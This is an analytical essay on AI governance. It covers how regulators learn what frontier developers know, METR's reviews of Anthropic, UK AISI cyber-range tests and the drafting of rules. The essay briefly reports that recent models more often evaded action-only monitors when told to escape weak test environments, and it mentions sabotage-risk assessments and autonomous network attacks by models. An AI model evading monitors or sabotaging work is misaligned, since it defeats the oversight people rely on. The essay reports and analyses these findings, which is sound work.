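The Midas Project could dispute OpenAI's reading of the *Preparedness Framework* because OpenAI had published the framework, the model's rating and its reasons for leaving out a safeguard. Many similar disputes probably never start because only the developer has the relevant facts. Economists call it information asymmetry when one side knows much more than the other.

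### What only the developer knows

Some models are unknown outside the company that trained them. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff were already using its most capable internal model in their work. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", but officials who don't know that training has begun can't ask whether an assessment was appropriate, so the developer's judgment goes unchallenged.

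Companies also choose which tests to run and which scores to publish. OpenAI based its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. Critics could argue that the framework's wording supported their interpretation, but they had no test results of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

Regulators also have trouble learning about incidents. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. California alleges that OpenAI admitted more losses of control to the state's attorney general than it had disclosed publicly. A company that promises to deal with serious incidents also makes the first decision about which incidents were serious.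 Sometimes the company doesn't know about an incident either. OpenAI says it heard of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

Outsiders find it just as hard to judge how strong a safeguard is. A filter might stop a casual user but fail against a patient attacker after a weekend's work. The company's testers know roughly how long such an attack takes, but the company tells outsiders only that the filter is "robust".

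The hardest knowledge to pass on is what staff have learned from experience and never written down, such as which benchmark overstates a model's ability. In 2026, METR spent weeks examining Anthropic's data to find out what might limit the company's progress. Its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, according to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An official who read only the first batch of documents might have kept the initial, mistaken understanding.

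### Why silence doesn't give a weak developer away

Economic theory offers a reason to worry less. In 1981 the American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller may gain nothing by hiding a product's quality. They assumed that the seller can prove a claim at no cost and can stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose five developers have each promised robust filters against questions about biological weapons. Each has measured how long skilled testers need to break its filters, and the results are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 hours. Officials know the five results but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, they credit everyone with the average, 60 hours. The developers at 80 and 100 hours then have a reason to publish. Once they do, the three that haven't published average 40 hours, so the developer at 60 publishes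 too. The last two now average 30, so the developer at 40 publishes, and officials can infer that the remaining one got 20.

The reasoning holds for any set of results. The best result in a silent group is always above that group's average, so the developer that has it gains by publishing. This repeats until officials can infer that a developer that stays silent has the worst result. Officials would also have five figures to compare, and could use them to specify how many hours "robust" requires.

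Frontier AI doesn't meet these assumptions. Publishing proof can hurt a developer, because a report on how testers broke a filter can help others break it, and details of training help competitors. Suppose each developer thinks publishing would hurt it as much as losing 25 hours of credit. The developer at 100 hours still publishes, since it gains 40. The remaining four average 50, so the developer at 80 gains 30 and publishes. The remaining three average 40, so the developer at 60 would gain only 20 and doesn't publish. Officials then can't distinguish a developer whose filters last 60 hours from one whose filters fail in 20.

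Officials also may not know whether a result exists. Suppose publishing is free again, but there are five more developers that never ran the test, and officials assume that untested filters would last 60 hours. The developers with results of 60, 80 and 100 publish them. The silent group now contains the five untested developers and the two with results of 20 and 40, and its average is about 51 hours. The weakest developer gets credit for more than twice its actual result, because officials can't tell it apart from the untested ones. If officials have never heard of the model, they don't notice that its developer is silent.

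The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about which news is bad. A developer may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that alarming statements from AI companies could be part of their marketing, according to the Swiss financial news site cash.ch. She added that companies shouldn't put systems they call very dangerous on the market.

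### Notice before training

The Seoul commitments partly address the drawbacks of public disclosure. Companies that can't publish a detail should still share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes eight kinds of information that a company could share before a large training run.

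| What the company would share | How officials could use it | Main objection to publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule tests and prepare public services | Reveals release plans |
| Expected computing power | See whether a legal threshold applies | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Look for biological data or a risk of tampering | Gives away valuable datasets and may invite copyright suits |
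| Expected capability level | Prepare for a risk threshold the model may approach | Reveals likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring during training | Judge whether staff would notice surprises | May expose cyber weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Confirm that nobody is running a secret training run | Reveals costs and may attract attackers |
| Physical, staff and cyber security | Judge whether someone could steal or sabotage the model | Shows attackers where to look |
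| Testers, their resources and their time | Check later whether the promised tests took place | May make testers a target |

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that companies already have all of this, so the paperwork would cost little next to the training run. Where full publication is risky, he suggests a short public statement and a longer private one. A company could say publicly that its security meets its commitments, and tell the government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. He finds some objections weak. For example, a very large cluster is already hard to hide because satellites can see its gas turbines and power lines.

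The most useful idea in the paper is to compare the entries. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If a company said it would use five times as much computing power as last time but expected no new dangerous abilities, officials could see that this was odd without seeing the model, and ask why before training began.

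That check has become weaker. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. A forecast based on computing power alone would therefore have underestimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. If the company had underestimated it too, officials would have had no mismatch to ask about.

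Belfield also leaves much of the Seoul wording open. For dates, computing power, data and expected capability, he concludes that companies and governments must weigh the drawbacks of publication against the benefits, which is roughly what "as appropriate" already meant. He covers the period before training more fully than training itself, where the main item is a monitoring plan rather than a duty to report the findings. He could cite President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as an existing requirement to share some of this information, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Still, even the two dates would help a great deal, because officials who know that a model is in training can notice when the company stops talking about it.

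### Access by invitation

In May 2026 the European Commission could not yet use its powers to inspect models, so it depended on developers to offer access. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided whether the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency or another department would use the access. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had started that spring's debate on AI and hacking. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called those exchanges good but said it was too early to speculate about access, and he avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for any.

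Officials could learn very little from Anthropic's reserve. On the disclosure argument, OpenAI's offer should have made that reserve look like bad news, but Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, so it might simply have feared a leak. When journalists asked how the Commission would keep its access secure, Regnier gave no details.

Among European authorities, only the UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. The institute can't fine anyone, which may be one reason companies give it access. Its tests have given outsiders an official body's own measurements, which company reports can't provide, as when it supported OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra in December. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the same in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. But both bodies largely test what companies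 agree to hand over. Testing a model also doesn't show whether staff read the alerts when it runs inside the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

Outside reviewers can sometimes see more of a company's internal work than government testers do. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on whether two Claude models might sabotage human work. METR's next review was less favourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. The report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes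 that METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The third exercise was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR also worked closely with two of the company's best-informed researchers on the subject. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

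Comparing Anthropic's public and private accounts shows what such access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public sentence was defensible, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's broader finding that the public report understated the acceleration.

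METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in one of Anthropic's own promises. After reading the later assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An outsider without access to Anthropic's private figures could have disagreed with the company but would have had little evidence.

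Readers of the assessment still have to take a lot on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

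Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that sharing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap". This is a serious argument, since anyone worried by METR's findings should also worry about helping other companies go faster. But a company protecting only its commercial lead would have removed the same pages, and readers can't tell which motive was behind a particular cut. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and his duties include interpreting the policy that the missing evidence concerns.

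A labelled redaction is much better than an unlabelled one, because officials now know that the full report exists and roughly what the public version lacks. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report. Showing officials the evidence under secrecy rules would remove most of the downside Anthropic gave as its reason for cutting it, and would fit the Seoul promise to share sensitive detail with trusted actors.

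METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. Other evaluators have less freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon said something similar. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over whole reports.

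Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, which six METR staff have. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its review. It is reasonable to restrict an evaluator that is new to a company's secrets, but an evaluator hoping to move up a tier also has a reason to be lenient.

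According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the researchers' text in its report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public data, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies.

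### Safety cases and insiders

METR could identify the weak survey in Anthropic's February report because the company had set out an argument and METR could test each step. A safety case requires a developer to set out such an argument, giving reasons why its system is safe. Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers submit one before release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this would work. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or board uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Nuclear and aviation companies already use such documents.

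A safety case starts with an objective. In the paper's example, a system is too risky if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument might be that the system lacks the ability to cause such harm because it falls below red lines that experts have drawn. The evidence would include test results, a report from outside testers and a forecast of how much better the system could become after release. The scope sets when the case expires. In the paper's example, the developer must write a new case once further training exceeds a tenth of the compute used in the original training.

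This requires a company to show that it followed its safety framework and also to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. OpenAI would have had to argue that a High model without demonstrated autonomy was safe for large-scale use by staff, not merely that its framework allowed such use. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Under this rule, silence counts against the developer, as Grossman and Milgrom expected it would in the market.

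The developer still selects the evidence in a safety case. Nobody can test directly for a one in ten million chance, so any such estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, and only a well-informed reader will spot a bad one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance. They note that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. They list the capacity to review safety cases among the main things that developers and regulators still have to build.

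Employees can tell officials what their company left out. The AI Office now runs a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, a complaints tool open to anyone, and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. California law protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Insiders are probably the best source of knowledge that never gets into documents, and one of the few ways a regulator can learn about a model its developer hasn't mentioned.

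Vague promises make it harder for employees to speak up. If a company promised to monitor agents during every training run, an engineer who sees unmonitored runs can recognise the breach. But if the company promised "appropriate" monitoring, the engineer has to risk their career on an interpretation of that word. The AI Office could help by publishing examples of conduct it wants to hear about.

### The AI Office's first formal questions

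The European Commission used its new powers in late August 2026 to question AI developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, whether by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

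The questions cover several of the gaps in regulators' knowledge that let a developer's interpretation go unchallenged. A company that promised an "adequate number" of evaluators free access, as the Code of Practice asks, now has to tell officials what it gave those evaluators. The AI Office can also compare companies' answers to see whose interpretation of "adequate" differs from the rest.

Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can issue a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Mondaq adds that inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine, and that in serious cases the AI Office may restrict a model's availability in the EU.

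Before August the AI Office had relied on conversations with providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, called that phase "very cooperative" and thought the formal requests showed that officials now expected providers to have their documents ready. Virkkunen said that not every provider received the questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that in early September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic over their incidents. The Commission did not name the companies that had received requests.

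Regulators can't establish how a model behaves by requesting documents. In September the German trade site etailment, citing the technology news service Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on developers' statements. In May Regnier couldn't say how Brussels would keep a dangerous model safe, and these facilities would also give it a way to do so.

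### Candour, compulsion and staff

Formal requests and informal talks tend to produce different information. A company's lawyers will answer a formal question accurately but narrowly, because a misleading answer can lead to a fine. An engineer in an informal meeting may volunteer that a test was badly designed, which no official would have known to ask about. Engineers would stop making such remarks if the AI Office investigated each one. But if the Office never used its powers, companies would have little reason to share unfavorable information, and the friendly meetings could lead to regulatory capture.

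The AI Office could treat questions of fact differently from questions of judgement. Officials should be able to ask any developer, including those they get on well with, which models exist, what incidents happened and what the logs contain, and to require an answer. Whether a safeguard is adequate is a matter of judgement, and a company is more likely to discuss its doubts if it can raise them early without punishment. That leniency should end if the company hid a fact that mattered to the discussion. The UK institute may have gained its access partly because companies don't fear it, so the EU might also learn more by keeping its testers separate from the officials who prepare fines.

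Neither approach works unless someone at the regulator understands the answers. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it. METR's work gives a rough idea of the workload. Its team took about 11 weeks to study one question at one company, with help from two of that company's best-informed researchers. At that pace, one team would need more than eight years to study ten developers on each of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. Most questions won't need so much work, and teams get faster with practice, but a regulator would still need several teams, and the developers it oversees are competing to hire the same people.

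## How fast capability change outdates agreed meanings

METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company, and in that time a developer can train a model that makes the answer out of date. Agreed meanings become outdated in the same way. Officials and developers may settle what counts as an adequate test or a robust safeguard, then find a few months later that their interpretation no longer fits, even though the wording is the same. A test may stop separating dangerous models from safe ones, a figure used as a proxy for danger may no longer reflect it, or a safeguard may stop working.

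### Tests, proxies and safeguards that expire

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software, each with automated tests for the fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, partly to track how far models could work alone, which was then a risk category in its *Preparedness Framework*. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to the research group Epoch AI, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 70%, every leading model would have crossed that line by 2026, and the score would no longer have shown which of them deserved the most concern.

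The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a similar limit with its cyberattack tests. It measures each task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap on how much text it could process. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a maximum task length for the model.

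Officials can tell when a test has become too easy because scores bunch near the top, but it is harder to notice when a proxy stops tracking the risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, and it was a sensible proxy while more computing reliably produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods halved the requirement every eight months, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations today would take about an eighth as many in two years, so the new model would fall below the line. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, since more companies can cross the line with models that are well behind the leaders.

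The Act allows for some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The Commission can also change the threshold, which it is now reviewing. Until the threshold changes, a provider just below it can reasonably assume that it has no systemic-risk duties unless officials contact it.

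Safeguards can also stop working as models become more capable. Many developers use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and to block anything dangerous. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make this possible during AISI's pre-release testing of new models. It found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to AISI's summary, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and when told to escape from weak test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

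A monitor that misses more will raise fewer alerts, so a company could mistake a failing safeguard for a better-behaved model. An auditor who checks only that the monitor reads every session would give the same favourable report as last year. The only reliable way to notice the change is to keep testing the monitor against models that are trying to evade it. Politicians are making new promises that depend on monitoring. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for example, wants a global agreement under which "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", as quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Nobody can say what that requires without knowing how well monitors still work.

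### Three simulated networks in eight months

AISI's repeated tests of models' cyberattack capabilities in 2026 show how quickly an agreed meaning can become outdated. AISI builds simulated company networks, gives a model access and records how far the model gets. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. The network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI warned that networks like this would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

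By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a network with industrial control systems that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate zones for office, management and research systems, protected internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

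| Reported in 2026 | Network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: small, weakly defended | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower: industrial systems | Newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: hardened, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare.

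The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. These conditions weaken any claim about what the models could do to a well-run company, but they matter less for comparing models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, presumably with the same advantages.

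Suppose a developer promised in April to protect its model weights "against attacks that current AI systems can carry out". At that point the promise meant withstanding a model that sometimes took over a small, weakly defended network. Single sign-on, protected internal traffic and a locked-down administrator's computer would have seemed sufficient. By December, two different models had taken over a network with all three defenses in every completed run. "Current" is as ambiguous here as in the 2023 White House commitments. If it refers to April, the developer is still keeping its promise with outdated protection, but if it changes as models improve, the promise has become much more demanding without anyone agreeing to the change. A company's lawyers will prefer the earlier date, but its security staff need the later one, so the wording should specify which applies.

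The results also bear on "hardened", the undefined word in the Critical threshold that OpenAI restated in August. Zero Energy is an example of a hardened target, which is why the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. But Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category, called Elite. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could argue that only the Elite challenges are truly hardened. The disagreement would then be about which test to use, and the company would be choosing after seeing the scores.

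Public bodies have begun to suggest cutoff dates for relying on old assessments. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date. He also expected models that anyone can download to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

### When a precise rule pays for itself

Precise wording removes the argument about "current" and "hardened", but someone has to write it and later rewrite it. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, offers a way to compare the effort involved. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards, which are roughly what AI policy writers call principles, by when the law gets its content. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour has its content before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at excessive speed gets its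 content when a court judges a particular driver. The rule takes more effort to write because the drafters have to decide the answer in advance, and the standard takes more effort to use because every driver, lawyer and judge has to work it out again.

Let D be the extra cost of drafting the rule, s the saving each time somebody applies the rule instead of the standard, and n the number of times that happens. The rule pays if

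D < s × n

If the rule lasts T years and people apply it u times a year, the number of uses is n = u × T, and the rule is worthwhile only if T is greater than D ÷ (s × u).

A regulator might want to replace "adequate protection against hacking misuse" with a fixed test and a pass mark. In this illustrative example, designing the test costs €2 million more than writing the vague phrase. For each new model, arguing about what "adequate" means costs the developer and the regulator €150,000 in total, while running the test costs €50,000, a saving of €100,000. If ten developers each release four models a year, the test saves €4 million a year across the 40 models and recovers its extra design cost in six months.

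| How long the rule lasts | Uses | Total saving | After the €2 million drafting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80 | €8 million | €6 million gain |
| 1 year | 40 | €4 million | €2 million gain |
| 6 months | 20 | €2 million | Break-even |
| 3 months | 10 | €1 million | €1 million loss |

The regulator clearly should write the rule if it would last two years, but should keep the vague phrase if the rule would last only three months. The quality of the drafting is the same in both rows.

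The rule is less likely to repay its cost in frontier AI because so few companies would use it. If five developers each released two models a year, the rule would save €1 million a year and take two years to pay for itself. Zero Energy would have been even less worthwhile as a pass mark for the most advanced models, since AISI spent five months on it and the first new models tested on it beat it. It would still have some use for weaker models, because a regulator could use it to find out when a freely downloadable model reaches the level that GPT-6 Astra reached in 2026.

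The formula also leaves out the harm done when officials keep using an expired rule. Suppose they keep the test for six months too long and make 20 decisions with it. If each decision carries an extra 1% chance of clearing a model that does €50 million of damage, the expected loss is €10 million, more than the rule gained in the best row of the table. A regulator that is slow to withdraw rules should therefore write fewer of them.

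However, a second version usually costs less than the first. If updating the test took only €500,000, the update would pay for itself in six weeks at 40 uses a year. This favours tests with replaceable parts, such as a fixed procedure with a new set of challenges each quarter. Kaplow also noted that a standard becomes more like a rule once an early decision sets a precedent. Later users save the cost of arguing the point again, but the precedent can become outdated as easily as a drafted rule.

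Schuett and colleagues expect regulation of frontier AI to become more rule-based over time. Kaplow's comparison supports this prediction if rules start to last longer or more companies use them, but cyberattack tests became outdated faster in 2026. The useful life of procedural rules doesn't depend on what models can do. For example, California's duty to report a critical incident within 15 days will make as much sense in 2028 as now. Regulators can reasonably write firm rules for reporting, record-keeping and publication while keeping broad words, backed by replaceable tests, for how much protection is enough.

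### Review intervals against the rate of progress

Most regimes try to keep agreed meanings current by requiring regular reviews. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and SB 53 requires a similar yearly review. The Code also calls for an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's February 2026 policy called for a risk report every three to six months. Its original policy required tests every three months, which the company later extended to six.

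AISI's estimates show how much can change in these intervals. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The table applies AISI's two figures to each interval.

| Interval | Who reviews what | Growth in task length, doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
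|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Commission, the Code itself | 8 times | 34 times |
| 1 year | Company, its own framework | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 6 months | Company, its Model Report | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 months | Anthropic's original testing interval | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

A framework that suited the models of one January could therefore have to cover models that handle tasks almost six times as long by the next. Task length isn't the same as danger, and the figures are rough because AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. But leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so the figures in the right-hand column may be too low.

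A fixed review schedule can also become inadequate when the pace of progress changes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. If that is right, a six-month review at Anthropic now has to cover as much progress as a yearly review did before, even though the policy has not changed.

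Some developers tie reviews to growth in capability, so that reviews happen more often when progress speeds up. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, or after six months' worth of later improvements, whichever came first. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, used a sixfold increase. These triggers depend on the developer accurately estimating how much its methods have improved.

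The Code also requires a signatory to reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy. The Zero Energy result looks like reasonable grounds for any company whose cybersecurity tiers assumed that hardened networks were out of reach. But the company judges whether the effect is material before the AI Office hears about it.

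### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and the speed-up can be either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

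Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to apply safeguards when they could not rule out an ability, instead of waiting for proof of it. Anthropic has now treated a threshold as met because it thinks the ability is coming. This changed the evidence that triggers the threshold without requiring any change to its wording.

A company has good reason to act when it expects research to speed up, because proof will come only after the speedup has happened. Waiting for proof does more harm if each generation of models helps to build the next.

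The weakness of relying on a company's expectation that it will cross a threshold is that outsiders can't check it. Somebody else could examine a model to check its test score, but a forecast is the managers' own judgment, and another company with the same evidence could say it expects no such crossing. The filing's wording also doesn't settle METR's suggestion that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold with models it had, because it places the crossing in the future and doesn't change the company's account of its present position.

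Anthropic's duties for "highly capable" models, such as outside review and what remains of the pause commitment, depend on this threshold. If an expected speed-up makes today's best model highly capable, those duties have begun. If they begin only with the model that delivers the speed-up, Anthropic has announced crossing a threshold that so far requires little of it. The first reading fits the threshold's purpose better, because counting expected progress is useful only if it brings precautions forward.

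The statement carries some weight because it appears in a document for investors, and securities law punishes companies for misleading them. But investors may take a warning about rapid progress as good news about the company. Anthropic could make the statement more useful by publishing how large a speed-up it expects, by when, and how confident it is. Anyone could then check the forecast later, even if the evidence behind it stays secret.

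### Vague words that adapt, in both directions

The usual defence of vague wording is that it still applies as models become more capable. If the Seoul signatories had promised in 2024 to withhold any model that could complete The Last Ones, that test would no longer have been a useful warning of new danger by the middle of 2026. "Adequately mitigated" still applies to GPT-6.2 Astra. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, also argued in December that regulation would lag behind the technology. She called for an "adaptive moral framework" that would apply before anyone was compelled to follow it, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Stuart Harvey, who runs the software company Datactic, told ITPro that AI developers should instead face mandatory rules and "documented standards before production", because they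 haven't shown that they will act responsibly without regulation.

Vague words can take on new meanings as models change, but someone has to reinterpret them, usually the developer. "Adequate" needs to be read more strictly when models become more dangerous, but it can just as easily be read more loosely when a competitor gets ahead. A company that lowers a numerical standard has to publish a new number, as Anthropic did with its testing interval, whereas a company that relaxes its idea of "appropriate" may leave no record of the change.

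Replacing a test that models have beaten can weaken a safety commitment even when everyone acts in good faith. When models beat The Last Ones, AISI needed a harder network to keep measuring progress, and it was right to build one. But suppose a developer did the same with the test that triggers its safeguards. If its model failed the harder test, the developer would conclude that the model was below the threshold. The model would be as dangerous as before, but the threshold would have risen. A developer can avoid this by treating the old test as permanently passed, keeping its safeguards in force, and using the harder test only for the next level up.

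The claim that updates weaken promises is often right about voluntary frameworks, where the author can both rewrite the text and judge the result, but it is less persuasive where a regulator has to accept the new reading. Refusing all updates would be worse than allowing them in either case, since companies would be left keeping promises about outdated benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. The most important questions are who has to act when a reading goes out of date and what happens if nobody does.

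### Three ways to make readings expire safely

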